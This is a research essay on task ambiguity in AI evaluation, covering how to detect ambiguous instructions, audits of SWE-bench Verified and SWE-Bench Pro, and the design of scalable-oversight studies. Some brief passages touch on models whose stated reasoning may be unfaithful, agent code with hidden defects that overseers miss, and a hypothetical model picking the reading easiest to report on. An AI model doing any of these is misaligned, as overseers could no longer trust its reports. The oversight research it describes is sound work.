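Pooling samples from different models can reveal ambiguity that samples from one model miss. Mitsui (2026), in *Pinning Decisions Before Failure*, reports that on Orchid's tasks, two programs from the same model differed on 28% of inputs and two from different models on 57%. Some of the extra variety must come from differences in skill, so the same models need to attempt clear tasks as a comparison. Pooling still misses ambiguity when all the models make the same assumption, and each reading's share of the pool depends on which models the researcher chose. If three models contribute equal numbers of samples and each sticks to a different reading, each reading makes up a third of the pool, although one may be far more common among people.

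Changing how models express the task can help too. Dai and colleagues have a model write each description in two formal languages designed to make it hard to repeat the same line of thought. In one case study, disagreement between the two versions revealed an ambiguity in the task. Rewording the task in English is less promising. *Detect Before You Disambiguate* (2026) notes that a model asked to rephrase a question tends to choose one interpretation, which removes the ambiguity before anyone can measure it. Perturbing the question directly, without first interpreting it, separated ambiguous questions from clear ones more reliably than sampling answers or paraphrases.

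A more direct method is to ask models what a task leaves open. Mitsui built 40 programming tasks, each deliberately leaving one decision open, such as whether a sequence counts from zero or one. When a model reviewed finished code and tests alongside the description, it mentioned that decision in 4 of 30 reviews. When it reviewed the description for open questions, it found the decision in all 30. Two models could also write a pair of programs that settled a named decision in opposite ways, and for 92.5% of the tasks Mitsui obtained an input on which the two intended behaviours differed. So models can often describe and implement readings that might never appear in their samples.

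However, models raise too many points. A typical review raised seven, and only 17% of all points concerned the deliberate gap. The others may also have been real gaps, but most readers might settle them the same way. Yang and colleagues likewise found that models catch most ambiguous descriptions but also flag many clear ones.

Counting the readings a model lists isn't reliable either. Nahum and colleagues had models write possible clarifications of a question and tested whether the number of clarifications separated ambiguous questions from clear ones. On Min and colleagues' questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5's count reached an AUROC of 68.7%. On database questions, the counts from three models scored between 47.5% and 54.3%, about the same as guessing. Grouping the clarifications by meaning and weighting them by plausibility did better, averaging 63.3% across three datasets, compared with 60.9%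 for the best method based on answers. The gain is small, but the method used 4 to 26 times fewer output tokens and is less likely to label a question ambiguous when the model just doesn't know the answer.

Richter and Papadakis recommend treating variety as a sign of ambiguity but drawing no conclusion from its absence. They are right about uniform samples, but varied samples are imperfect evidence too, because clear tasks can also produce them. Suppose half the tasks in a pool are ambiguous, and samples vary on 40% of the ambiguous tasks and 15% of the clear ones. Then 73% of the tasks with varied samples are ambiguous, as are 41% of those with uniform samples. Variety is a good reason for someone to read the samples and find out why they differ.

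### The missing comparison

None of these studies compares how often people and models choose each reading of the same open-ended tasks. A poll like the one described earlier could do this if several models restated the same real requests as the human readers, and sorters then grouped all the restatements without knowing who or what wrote them. The requests should include clear tasks that are difficult and clear tasks with many acceptable results, to show how often the restatements from people and from models wrongly suggest that a task is ambiguous.

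With many tasks, twenty readers per task are enough to see whether the tasks that divide people also divide models, but too few to compare the share of readers who hold each reading on any one task. If 45% of all potential readers hold a reading, its share among twenty readers will typically be off by 11 percentage points. A study could instead poll a hundred people on fewer tasks, which would reduce the typical error to 5 points.

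Researchers would also need to know how closely two groups of people match in their readings. They could randomly split each task's readers into two halves, compare the halves with each other, and then compare each half with an equally large set of model samples. If the samples are about as close to each half as the halves are to each other, models can stand in for readers on tasks of that kind. Tasks where people disagree but all the models agree would be the most revealing. For those tasks, requesters or people assigned a particular reading should judge whether results that fit the other readings would be acceptable, since only they can show whether the models overlooked a difference that matters.

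## Can a measure taken beforehand screen out unclear tasks?

The best evidence comes from software benchmarks, where researchers have screened thousands of tasks for clarity and others have later checked the tasks that passed. Screening removes many unclear instructions, but also many clear ones. Most of the flaws found in the later checks came from hidden tests that required something not stated in the instruction. A measure based on the instruction alone would have missed these flaws.

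The tasks come from SWE-bench, a 2023 collection of real problems in 12 open-source Python projects. An AI agent gets a project's code and an issue, which is a bug report or request posted on GitHub. The agent changes the code, which must then pass tests that the agent never sees. The project's developers wrote those tests to confirm their own fix. An agent can therefore fail because it did poor work, because the issue was unclear, or because the tests accept only the developers' version of the fix.

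### The SWE-bench Verified screen

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 Python developers checked 1,699 of these tasks. To take part, the developers had to pass a trial based on 50 tasks that the company's engineers had carefully rated. Three developers separately rated each task, scoring both the description and the tests from 0 (no problem) to 3 (severe). OpenAI used the worst of the three ratings and removed any task that scored 2 or 3 on either scale, or that a developer flagged for another major problem.

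By this rule, 38.3% of the tasks had unclear descriptions and 61.1% had tests that might reject a valid solution. The screen removed 68.3% of the tasks overall, and 500 of the remaining tasks became SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI acknowledged it had probably removed too many.

The worst-rating rule lets a single developer remove a task. Suppose each of three developers independently catches 70% of bad tasks and wrongly flags 10% of good ones. All three miss a bad task with probability $0.3^3$, or 2.7%, so the rule removes about 97% of bad tasks. All three pass a good task with probability $0.9^3$, or about 73%, so the rule also removes about 27% of good tasks.

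| Votes needed to remove a task | Bad tasks removed | Good tasks removed |
|---|---|---|
| One of three | 97.3% | 27.1% |
| Two of three | 78.4% | 2.8% |
| All three | 34.3% | 0.1% |

In a pool of 1,000 tasks, 200 of them bad, the one-vote rule removes 195 bad tasks and 217 good ones, leaving 588 tasks, of which 5 are bad. Requiring two votes would leave 821 tasks, of which 43 are bad. The choice of rule should depend on whether keeping a bad task or losing a good one does more harm, as with the adjustable thresholds for nocuous ambiguity.

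A high flag rate also doesn't mean most of the flagged tasks are unclear. With these invented error rates, 38.3% of descriptions would be flagged if only about one in six were really unclear.

The real ratings suggest that many of the flags were contestable. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* (2026) reuses the ratings but keeps only the tasks on which all three developers agreed. Its counts imply that the developers split on about 590 of the roughly 650 tasks with flagged descriptions. All three called the description unclear for only about 60 tasks, or 4% of the 1,699.

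The developers' mistakes also weren't fully independent. The same study found tasks that all three had called clear even though essential information was available only through external links, which agents aren't allowed to open. In one, the user asks what "the `False, 1` parameters" are, but the code that contains them is in a linked picture. Adding votes doesn't help when every developer misses the same problem, so the true catch rate is probably lower than this kind of calculation suggests.

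For *MobileDev-Bench*, a benchmark of mobile apps, Fakorede, Upadhyay and colleagues (2026) had two annotators rate 541 tasks on the same scale and discuss their disagreements instead of counting votes. Of the descriptions, 57.1% scored 0, 27.4% scored 1, and the other 15.5% were excluded, which is less than half of OpenAI's rate. The tasks were different, but discussion should also lead to fewer exclusions because annotators can withdraw mistaken objections.

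### What the audits found

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a February 2026 audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. All 138 had passed the 2024 screen, but the engineers found material flaws in 59.4% of them.

The 59.4% flaw rate doesn't apply to all 500 tasks, because it comes from tasks that a model often failed, and flawed tasks are harder to pass. We can only calculate a minimum for the whole benchmark. The 59.4% represents 82 flawed tasks, which is 16.4% of the benchmark even if the other 362 tasks are perfect. That minimum is above the error rate of 5% to 10% that Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page gives as the research group's earlier estimate.

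*PAIChecker* (Wang, Xu and He, 2026) shows how strong this selection can be. Wang, Xu and He examined all 500 tasks for mismatches between the issue and the developers' fix, and found them in 68 (13.6%). The rate was 41.2% among the 34 tasks that none of 131 agents had solved, compared with 5.7% among the tasks that more than 100 agents had solved.

Some of the tasks that models pass may also be flawed. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that its auditors considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a new option called `edit_only`, which the issue didn't specify. The model's reasoning showed that it remembered the option from the project's release notes. A search for flaws that starts with the tasks that models fail would miss such a task.

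The company then recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of longer tasks, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing it in July 2026. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter first flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. Investigator agents then examined those tasks, and a researcher made the final judgment that 200 were broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Five engineers also reviewed each of the 286 tasks and together found 249 broken, or 34.1% of the benchmark.

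Nobody gave the 445 unflagged tasks the same close review, so both counts could be too low. The filter also used models' attempts at each task, so it wasn't a measure taken beforehand. The post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes an independent audit of the whole set, which estimated that 15% to 24% of the tasks can't be solved because of ambiguity or narrow tests.

### Unclear instructions and demanding tests

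Of the 82 flawed tasks in the February audit, 49 had tests that enforced details of the developers' solution. Another 26 had tests for features the description didn't mention, and 7 had other problems. Four examples from these studies show how much a careful reader could have noticed without seeing the tests.

| Project | What the issue says | What goes wrong | Visible from the issue and code? |
|---|---|---|---|
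| matplotlib | Asks what certain parameters are | The code in question is in a linked picture | Yes |
| scikit-learn | A `copy` option has no effect | The tests require a warning that the option is being retired, in exact words | Partly |
| pylint | Diagrams should show Python's type hints | The tests import a function by a name that the issue never gives | No |
| sympy | A function misses one root of an equation | The tests also cover two other bugs | No |

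The scikit-learn issue contains both kinds of flaw. Its author ends by asking, "Is there anything I am missing?" Some readers would make the option work and others would remove it. A poll could reveal that ambiguity, but not the wording of the warning, which the developers settled in a later discussion.

Readers of the pylint issue would probably all agree on what it asks for. They might give their functions different names, but the person who asked for type hints has no reason to care. The choice of names is open-ended rather than unclear, yet the tests can fail a solution because of it.

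Whether the instruction or the test is at fault is partly a matter of labeling. If the sympy issue had mentioned all three bugs, or if the tests had covered only one, there would be no mismatch. OpenAI called this kind of problem a "wide" test in February and an underspecified prompt in July. So counts of "underspecified" tasks from different audits can include different kinds of problems.

If the developers had screened only the instructions in 2024 and removed the tasks with unclear descriptions, between 37% and 49% of the remaining tasks would still have had flagged tests. This range depends on how many tasks had both problems. Descriptions were flagged in 38.3% of tasks and tests in 61.1%, but only 68.3% of tasks were removed, so at least 31.1% had both. Fakorede and colleagues' figures are less extreme, with 84 unclear descriptions, 99 sets of inadequate tests, and 55 tasks in both groups.

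Wang and colleagues use a stricter criterion for unclear instructions that doesn't depend on the tests. They call an issue incomplete if one of the project's maintainers had to ask for missing information, or if the discussion later changed what the issue required. Only 18 of the 500 Verified tasks were incomplete by this definition. That is probably an undercount, because the tasks had already passed one screening and a maintainer who confidently misread an issue would not have asked for more information. Still, it supports the view that unclear wording accounts for a minority of the remaining flaws.

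Hidden tests exist before any model attempts the task, so comparing them with the instruction is a legitimate advance check, although it doesn't measure how many interpretations the instruction allows. An oversight study would need to compare the expert's answer key with the instruction in the same way.

### Automated screens

Human screening takes an hour of work and costs about \$100 per task, according to figures that *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* cites. Language models can rate a task for less than a cent, but their ratings often differ from people's.

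Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues (2026) built the very large training set in *SWE-rebench V2* by keeping only tasks whose descriptions three models all rated adequate, which cut the collection from 41,349 tasks to 33,049. They also tested several possible filters against OpenAI's human ratings. When three models had to agree, people had also flagged 88% of the tasks the models flagged, but the models found only 6% of the tasks people had flagged.

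That 6% probably doesn't describe the filter they used. One model alone found 22% in the same test, and a rule that removes a task when any of three models flags it should find at least as many as each model does alone. The low figure makes sense only if the test required all three models to flag a task, whereas the stated rule requires only one. The human labels also make the models look worse than they are. A filter that flagged exactly the descriptions all three developers considered unclear would find only about 9% of the tasks that at least one of them flagged.

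Showing a screener the answer can make it miss more unclear descriptions. In the same tests, one model found 24% of the descriptions that people had flagged when it saw only the issue. When it also saw the developers' fix and tests, it found 10%, though a larger share of its flags were correct. A description may look more complete to a reader who already knows what it was supposed to mean. Badertdinov and colleagues chose the version that included the fix and tests because they cared most about avoiding false flags.

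*Well-Specified and Well-Tested?*, from October 2026, presents ExLabel, a tool meant to teach a model the annotators' standards. ExLabel rates tasks that people have already labeled, compares its ratings with theirs, and stores lessons from its successes and mistakes. For each new task, it looks up the relevant lessons. Its F1 score on clarity ranged from 52% to 65% for Python tasks and from 25% to 38% for tasks in seven other languages, depending on the model.

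The best Python score works out to 11 of 18 unclear tasks found and 5 of 282 clear ones wrongly flagged. In the other languages, the best version found 9 of 26 unclear tasks and wrongly flagged 13 of 547 clear ones. When few tasks are unclear, even a low false-alarm rate produces many false alarms. These were also the easy cases, because the study left out every task on which the human annotators disagreed.

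Models do better when they compare the instruction with the tests. In November 2026, Aggarwal and Hu asked Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol whether every reasonable correct fix would pass a task's tests (*Spec-Test Coverage Gap*). Each model gave a score from 1 to 4, and a task counted as flawed only if both gave it at least a 3. On tasks with known answers, the pair caught 89% of those with overly strict tests and wrongly flagged 4% of the good ones. GPT-6.1 Sol alone caught 94% but wrongly flagged 18%.

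The panel flagged 23% of the full Verified benchmark and 35% of the full Pro benchmark. The table compares these rates with those from the other checks, which used different definitions of a flaw.

| Check | Tasks reviewed closely | Flawed tasks | Share of benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified, OpenAI | 138 | 82 | At least 16% |
| Verified, Wang and colleagues | 500 | 68 | 14% |
| Verified, Aggarwal and Hu | 500 | 117 | 23% |
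| Pro, OpenAI's agents | 286 | 200 | 27% |
| Pro, OpenAI's engineers | 286 | 249 | 34% |
| Pro, Aggarwal and Hu | 731 | 258 | 35% |

To check the flags on Verified, Aggarwal and Hu had Claude loosen the suspect tests and reran 2,186 fixes that had failed them; 61% now passed. When Claude loosened tests that neither model had flagged, 29% of the failed fixes passed. Some of the newly passing fixes may still be wrong, but the gap is good evidence that the panel often identified a real problem without seeing any agent's work.

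### How far people agree on the labels

The two models on the panel agreed only moderately about which tasks were flawed. Their chance-corrected agreement (kappa) was 0.61 on Verified and 0.62 on Pro, compared with 0.82 on the tasks with known answers. Those tasks were clear cases by design, so the 4% false-alarm rate may not hold for borderline ones.

People disagree with ambiguity labels too. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) presents a benchmark of 201 office tasks, some of them deliberately ambiguous. For example, a user asks an agent to forward Alice's "Q3 Plan" email when the thread contains two with that subject. In a small check, volunteers judged whether tasks needed clarification and reached a clear majority on 61. The majority agreed with 10 of the 13 "ambiguous" labels and 40 of the 48 "clear" ones.

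That is 82% agreement, but since most of the tasks were clear, kappa is only about 0.53. If a researcher had used the labels to screen these 61 tasks, 48 would have remained, and the volunteers thought 8 of those needed clarification. The sample is too small for a precise error rate, but it shows that labels can be open to dispute even when researchers planted the ambiguity themselves.

Agreement can be much higher when annotators answer a narrower question. *IdeaAMBIG* (2026) had annotators judge whether a description of a research idea was ready to turn into code, and they reached a kappa of 0.84 on real descriptions and 0.92 on artificial ones. But *Writing Bug Reports for Software Repair Agents* (2026) had two researchers mark what kinds of information the 500 Verified issues contain, and their median kappa was 0.57. Because agreement varies this much, it is worth measuring on one's own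 tasks before using a screen.

### When the surrounding code settles the question

An issue that looks ambiguous on its own may be clear to someone who can see the project. For example, an issue might ask for an error on invalid input without naming the type of error. If every similar function in the project raises the same type, a competent developer will use that type. OpenAI gave its investigator agents the full code so that they could distinguish ambiguity that nearby code resolves from information that is missing. The coding system in *Unlocking Model Potentials Through Adaptive Multi-Agent Scaffolding for Efficient Issue Resolution* (2026) rates the quality of each issue and, if it is low, searches the project for the missing context before attempting a fix.

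Aggarwal and Hu didn't show their panel the code, and they acknowledge that this can cause errors in both directions. One of their examples concerns a date-selection widget in Django, a toolkit for building websites. The issue says that the widget shouldn't crash when someone submits an enormous year, but not what it should return instead. For other invalid dates, the widget already returns whatever the user submitted, so a developer who looked at the code might well do the same for this one. But the hidden test requires the text "0-0-0", so it rejects this sensible reading of the issue.

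Access to the code doesn't guarantee a good judgment either. In *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?*, general coding agents that could explore the project reached an F1 score of at most 53% on clarity. Another Django issue asked developers to retire a feature, and its test checked the exact wording of the warning. The agents found other tests in the project that did the same and concluded that this one was fair, but a developer couldn't work out the required wording from that convention.

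Readers who screen tasks for ambiguity, like readers who are polled for their interpretations, need the same context as whoever will do the task. If they rate the task's ambiguity once without that context and once with it, the difference between the ratings shows how much of the apparent ambiguity the context removes.

### The tasks that remain

Screening changes the mix of tasks as well as their quality. Developers estimated that 22% of the tasks in the original SWE-bench sample would take an experienced engineer more than an hour. In SWE-bench Verified, the share is 9% (45 of 500 tasks), even though OpenAI kept as many of the longer tasks as it could.

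We estimate that long tasks were about a third as likely as shorter ones to pass the screen. About 377 of the 1,699 tasks were long, and if the 45 long tasks in Verified are the only ones that passed, their pass rate was 12%. About 540 tasks passed in total, so the rate for shorter tasks was around 37%.

Larger tasks leave more room for gaps in the description, and their tests have more chances to check for something it doesn't state. In the Python data from *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?*, the developers' fixes averaged 74 lines for unclear tasks and 26 for clear ones, even though the unclear tasks had shorter descriptions (156 words versus 202). Screening out unclear tasks can therefore easily favor small ones.

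This complicates any comparison of scores before and after screening. GPT-4o solved 16% of the original benchmark and 33.2% of Verified. OpenAI checked whether the score rose only because the remaining tasks were easier, and found that scores also rose among tasks with similar time estimates. Removing impossible tasks would produce that rise, but so would removing the harder tasks within each time band.

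Screening also affects rankings. When Wang and colleagues removed their 68 mismatched tasks from Verified, 84 of the 131 agents changed rank, mostly by one or two places.

Losing good tasks matters less when there are plenty. In *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?*, ExLabel discarded 3,276 of 5,000 training tasks for unclear descriptions or inadequate tests. A model trained on solutions to the rest solved 66.2% of Verified, compared with 54.4% for one trained on the unfiltered set. A study that needs a few dozen long, realistic tasks would have too few left after discarding two-thirds of them.

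Repairing flawed tasks preserves more of the original mix than removing them. Aggarwal and Hu describe a revision of SWE-Bench Pro whose creators collected 119 publicly reported problem tasks and rewrote 102 of them. 75 of those had tests that were too narrow, so the revision could keep the tasks and accept more of their correct solutions.

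## Should oversight studies exclude ambiguous tasks or group them?

Benchmark owners can fix an unclear task by deciding what it should have meant. People who oversee real work often get tasks that nobody has clarified, so researchers who study oversight have a harder choice. They can exclude ambiguous tasks, group them by degree of ambiguity and report results for each group, or accept a correct answer to any reasonable interpretation. The choice matters because differences in interpretation can drastically lower a score even when nobody supervises badly.

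### The agreement ceiling

Two of the manager's twenty readers, picked at random, interpret the task the same way about 26% of the time. Suppose one of them oversees the model's work and the other is the expert who grades it, accepting only reports that follow her own interpretation. Even if the overseer always gets a flawless report on what "better" means to them, the expert will accept it only about 26% of the time. Better supervision can't raise that rate.

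This assumes that the overseer and the expert come from the same pool and read the request separately, that the model follows the overseer's reading, and that the expert can tell which reading a report follows. The 26% is an average over possible experts. If the expert reads the request as asking for faster replies, eight of the other nineteen readers agree with her, so the ceiling is 42%. If she reads it as asking for lower cost, none of them agree with her, so the ceiling is zero.

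An overseer who reads the task differently can also pass by luck if the report contains only a yes or no. If that happens half the time, the perfect overseer scores 63%, so a misunderstanding looks like mediocre supervision.

The ceiling also makes improvements harder to detect. Let $A$ be the chance that the overseer and the expert agree on how to read the task, and $q$ the chance that the overseer gets a good report under their own reading. If the two are independent and nobody passes by luck, the score is $A \times q$. A new oversight method that raises $q$ from 60% to 80% would then raise the score only from 15.5% to 20.6%. A study would need about 870 independent attempts with each method to have an 80% chance of detecting that improvement at the usual 5% significance level. If the overseer and the expert always shared a reading, it would need about 80 with each method.

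Shared context raises the ceiling. If context gives both people the same reading with probability $c$, and otherwise they read independently, the ceiling becomes

$$c + (1 - c)A$$

With $c$ at 70%, agreement between readers rises from 26% to 78%. Reaching 90% requires a $c$ of about 87%. Context that only narrows the options helps less. If it ruled out everything except faster replies and higher satisfaction, two readers picked at random from the fourteen who hold those readings would still agree only 51% of the time.

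The evaluation group METR has some evidence of this effect. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West, Becker and colleagues (2025) had people grade solutions to real problems from one of METR's code projects. Scores from the project's maintainers correlated at 0.88 to 0.91, while scores from outside contractors correlated at only 0.50 to 0.60. One problem report said little more than that a statistical procedure didn't reweight its runs. A maintainer solved it in 20 minutes and got full marks, while a contractor took 113 minutes and scored 0.25 out of 1. The test covered only a handful of problems. The maintainers also had more relevant knowledge, so shared interpretations of the tasks probably explain only part of the gap.

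Ambiguity is a much smaller problem in multiple-choice tests. *Healthy LLMs?* (2025) describes a benchmark on British public health guidance in which a manual review of 800 questions found about 5.5% ambiguous or invalid. Most of those had two equally good options. A perfect test-taker would still match the answer key about half the time on these questions, so the estimated maximum score is 97%.

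### The case for excluding ambiguous tasks

If everyone reads a task the same way, researchers can look for the causes of failure in the supervision itself. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) shows how useful this is. In one experiment, 106 people each answered 48 two-choice questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an artificial language. They saw GPT-4's answer, which was right 75% of the time, and then researched online for about 20 minutes. About half of them also got GPT-4's suggestions about what to check. Accuracy was 73% with the suggestions and 74% without them, which was not a significant difference. A separate group of ten people without AI help also averaged 73%.

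Experts had checked that every question had a clear correct answer. Without that check, defenders of the method could have blamed the result on people misreading the questions. The researchers could also see that people became more confident in GPT-4's answers after doing research, even when those answers were wrong.

The same argument applies outside oversight. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) uses pairs of questions to test whether models' stated reasoning reflects how they reach their answers. A model that reads an ambiguous pair in two ways could look dishonest, so the study filters out doubtful pairs, which also removes some clear ones. In a random sample of 200 pairs that passed the filter, 2% were still ambiguous.

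GPQA, a benchmark of 448 four-choice science questions, selects for expert agreement. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), experts in the relevant field scored 65%, while skilled non-experts scored 34% after an average of more than half an hour of web research. This gap makes GPQA well suited to sandwiching. Its "Diamond" subset has 198 questions that most non-experts got wrong. On each question, either both experts who checked it chose the intended answer, or one did and the other made a clear mistake.

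Agreement between experts doesn't guarantee that a question is objective, because they can choose the intended answer for a wrong reason. A post on an NYU website therefore estimates that between 74% and 100% of Diamond questions are objectively correct. For *FindTheFlaws* (2025), new experts worked through the subset and disagreed with the question writers on seven questions (3.5%), which suggests that the true share is near the top of that range. Selecting for agreement removes ambiguous questions, but it also removes clear questions that are too hard for one of the experts.

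### What exclusion leaves out

Bowman and colleagues' experiment excluded almost all ambiguity. It used practice exam questions from MMLU and questions from QuALITY, which tests understanding of stories about 5,000 words long. People had five minutes per QuALITY question, too little time to read the story. For each set, the results cover four people, who answered 100 questions with a chat model's help and 100 others without it.

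| | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts, published estimates | 90.0% | 93.5% |

The researchers had dropped one participant from each group for doing too well alone. Recchia and colleagues later reanalysed the MMLU data and found that people were right less often after longer conversations with the model. They suggest that people did well mostly by answering what they knew and deferring to the model on the rest, a strategy that will stop working once models know everything their overseers know. Another possible explanation is that harder questions led to longer conversations.

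Bowman and colleagues themselves call unambiguous multiple-choice questions a "relatively unrealistic" setting. Their participants found the model less helpful when a question was open to interpretation, such as one about a story's message, because the model tended to invent details or rely on weak evidence. If that holds more generally, a study that excludes ambiguous tasks will overstate how helpful this kind of assistance is.

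Bowman and colleagues also showed participants the correct answer after each question. On ambiguous tasks, this would teach overseers which interpretations the answer key uses, raising the highest accuracy they could reach as the experiment went on. It made little difference here, since participants' accuracy with the model improved by only 0.7 points between the first and second halves.

The work that most needs oversight may also be hard to make unambiguous. Bowkis and colleagues argue that AI safety research depends heavily on fuzzy tasks, because researchers can't safely deploy a dangerous model to see what it does and have to judge what indirect evidence implies. Even a task that looks routine, such as having an AI system search another model for bad behaviour, requires choices about which behaviours to look for and how to interpret the results. Fuzzy tasks aren't always ambiguous, so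 a screen based on how people read the instruction would keep many of them, while one that required experts to agree on the answer, as GPQA's does, would remove most.

Clear instructions don't make tasks equally easy to oversee. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people used a coding agent on six short Python tasks, each with a brief that gave all the requirements. In a third of the attempts, the agent's code had a hidden defect but passed the checks that participants could run. Participants fixed 28 of 71 such defects, and the share fixed varied widely between tasks.

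| Task | Hidden defect | Share who fixed it |
|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping class times | Also merges back-to-back classes | 8% |
| List who attended each class | Drops people from their second class | 25% |
| Report each machine's current status | Keeps the first reading instead of the latest | 33% |
| Build a waiting list | Keeps a person's first listed request, not their earliest | 45% |
| Merge duplicate tags | Separates tags that differ only in capital letters | 50% |
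| Add up members' charges | Ignores refunds | 75% |

Only eleven or twelve people encountered each defect, but the gap between the extremes is too large to be due to chance. The 95% intervals are 1% to 35% for the class times and 47% to 91% for the charges. Average confidence stayed between 3.8 and 4.5 out of 5 on all six tasks.

Since the briefs were complete, most of this spread probably reflects how easy each defect was to notice. With a looser brief, the cause would be much less clear. Some readers would think a class ending at ten overlaps with one starting at ten, and would accept the agent's code because it matched their reading of the task. Polling people on the brief could show how common that reading is.

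### Accepting several answers

Researchers can keep ambiguous tasks and still remove the ceiling by changing what counts as correct. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) defines an ambiguous question as one that has several valid interpretations but an answer key that allows only one, so the defect is partly in the key. If the expert accepts a sound report on any of the six readings of the manager's request, the perfect overseer's score rises from 26% to 100%.

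The danger is that almost any answer passes. If replies got faster while customers grew less satisfied, "yes" and "no" are each correct under some reading, so a random guess would always be marked correct. Overseers therefore have to state their reading, and the expert has to check the whole analysis against it. Even then, a model could choose the reading that is easiest to report on and give the manager a report she doesn't want.

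Marking may also be less reliable for ambiguous tasks. In *DEEPAMBIGQA* (2025), annotators checked answers to 90 ambiguous and 90 unambiguous questions. About 91% of the answers in each set were correct, but the annotators' chance-corrected agreement was 0.53 on the ambiguous set and 0.77 on the unambiguous set. Reports on open-ended work would probably be even harder to mark.

When a study accepts several readings of a task, it measures whether people can supervise the job as they understand it, whereas accepting only the requester's reading measures whether she gets what she wanted. Both are worth knowing, and a study can report both if the expert marks each result twice, once by each standard.

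### Grouping tasks

A single average over clear and ambiguous tasks can hide large differences between them. METR's work on long tasks is the nearest precedent for reporting the two groups separately, although it measures what AI agents can do alone rather than how well people oversee them. Kwa and colleagues rated each of their longer tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, such as whether a single mistake could do permanent damage. The factor closest to ambiguity, "non explicit scoring description", applies when a task doesn't fully explain how it will be scored, leaving real doubt about what to do. Another factor is whether a result could meet the stated conditions and still be useless for its evident purpose.

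The average task had 3.2 of the 16 factors, and none had more than eight. Kwa and colleagues estimate that writing a good research paper would have between nine and fifteen. When they split the tasks into a messier and a cleaner half, success was lower on the messier half but improved at a similar rate. On tasks that take people less than an hour, success rose by about 40 percentage points in both halves between January 2023 and May 2025.

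People can draw very different conclusions from such a split. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* argues that the messier half should have been the headline result, since no model exceeded 30% on those tasks and they are the most realistic. METR put more weight on the trend. Readers could debate this only because METR had published results for each half.

None of the oversight studies described here groups its tasks by number of readings. METR's factors don't group tasks this way either, because a task can be messy for many reasons and still have only one reading.

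### A design with three bands

Suppose researchers want to test an assistant that helps overseers check reports. Before any model attempts a task, ten people like the future overseers and ten like the future experts restate the task in their own words. Sorters group the restatements without knowing who wrote them. The task's score is the share of the hundred possible overseer-expert pairs whose restatements are in the same group.

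The researchers set the band boundaries before they see any scores. Tasks with at least 80% agreement go in the clear band, those with 50% to 79% in the middle band, and the rest in the ambiguous band. They keep polling candidate tasks until each band has twenty.

Twelve overseers then attempt each task, and six of them, chosen at random, get the assistant. Nobody sees the same task twice, but everyone does some tasks with the assistant and some without. Each overseer submits a report and states how they interpreted the task. The expert writes down her own interpretation before seeing any reports, then grades each report against both her interpretation and the overseer's, without knowing who had help.

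In the invented results below, the assistant raises success under the overseer's own reading from 50% to 80% in every band.

| Band | Average agreement | Success under the expert's reading, without the assistant | With the assistant | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 90% | 45% | 72% | 27 points |
| Middle | 60% | 30% | 48% | 18 points |
| Ambiguous | 30% | 15% | 24% | 9 points |

The assistant helps equally with ambiguous and clear tasks, by 30 points. Marking only against the expert's reading makes it seem to help a third as much with the ambiguous ones, and the ceiling accounts for the whole difference. Grouping the tasks without marking them twice would therefore have been misleading.

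Suppose the assistant also prompts overseers to ask the requester what she means, which raises agreement with the expert from 30% to 60% in the ambiguous band. Success in that band would rise from 15% to 48%, a gain of 33 points, which is larger than the gain in the clear band. A study that excluded ambiguous tasks could not detect this benefit, which may be the most valuable one an assistant can provide.

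### What could go wrong

Ambiguous tasks are often harder in other ways. Kwa and colleagues found that messier tasks tended to take longer and that very few short tasks were messy. Each additional messiness factor went with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower than a task's length alone would predict. Comparing people with and without the assistant on the same task cancels out the task's basic difficulty. But an assistant may help more or less with hard tasks, whether or not they are ambiguous. The best protection against confusing difficulty with ambiguity is to include pairs of tasks made by controlled removal.

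Even those pairs need checking, because one change can affect people and models differently. In one METR task, people and agents searched a set of files for a fact in "the AR report". The researchers then gave the files and folders meaningless names and stopped naming the report in the instruction. People took 53 minutes instead of 24, but the success rate of OpenAI's o1 model rose from 34% to 50%. Under the original instruction, the model had often searched for the exact words "AR report", found nothing because the document was called the "ARA report", and guessed. It searched more widely when the instruction didn't name the report.

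With only ten readers from each group, some tasks will end up in the wrong band. If both groups split 80 to 20 between two readings, the true agreement is 68%, but with a poll of this size the task would land in the clear band 21% of the time and in the ambiguous band about 1% of the time. Errors like this make the bands look more alike than they are. The researchers can poll more people about any task that scores close to a boundary, if they set that rule in advance. They should also plot each task's gain against its score, which uses more information than sorting tasks into three bands.

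The number of tasks limits precision more than the number of people does. In Recchia and colleagues' longer experiment, differences between questions were about three times as large as differences between participants. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a similar weakness in a set of about 230 tasks, where the results depend heavily on which kinds of task happen to be common at a given length.

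Suppose the assistant's true effect in the three-band design typically varies by 15 points from task to task. With twenty tasks and twelve overseers per task, the gain under the overseers' own readings would have a margin of error of about 13 points in each band. Doubling the overseers would reduce the margin to 10 points, and doubling the tasks would reduce it to 9 for the same number of attempts. With only twenty tasks, the margin would not fall below about 7 points however many overseers took part. The difference between two bands would have a margin of about 19 points with the original numbers of tasks and overseers, so the study could detect only a large effect of ambiguity. A smaller study would do better to use two bands or estimate a single trend across all the tasks.

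Semantic collapse can make an ambiguous task look clear if researchers save money by replacing the poll with samples from the model that will do the work. If that model always takes the manager to mean faster replies, its samples would put her request in the clear band. Overseers who accept the model's reports would then seem to fail at an easy task whenever the expert means satisfaction.

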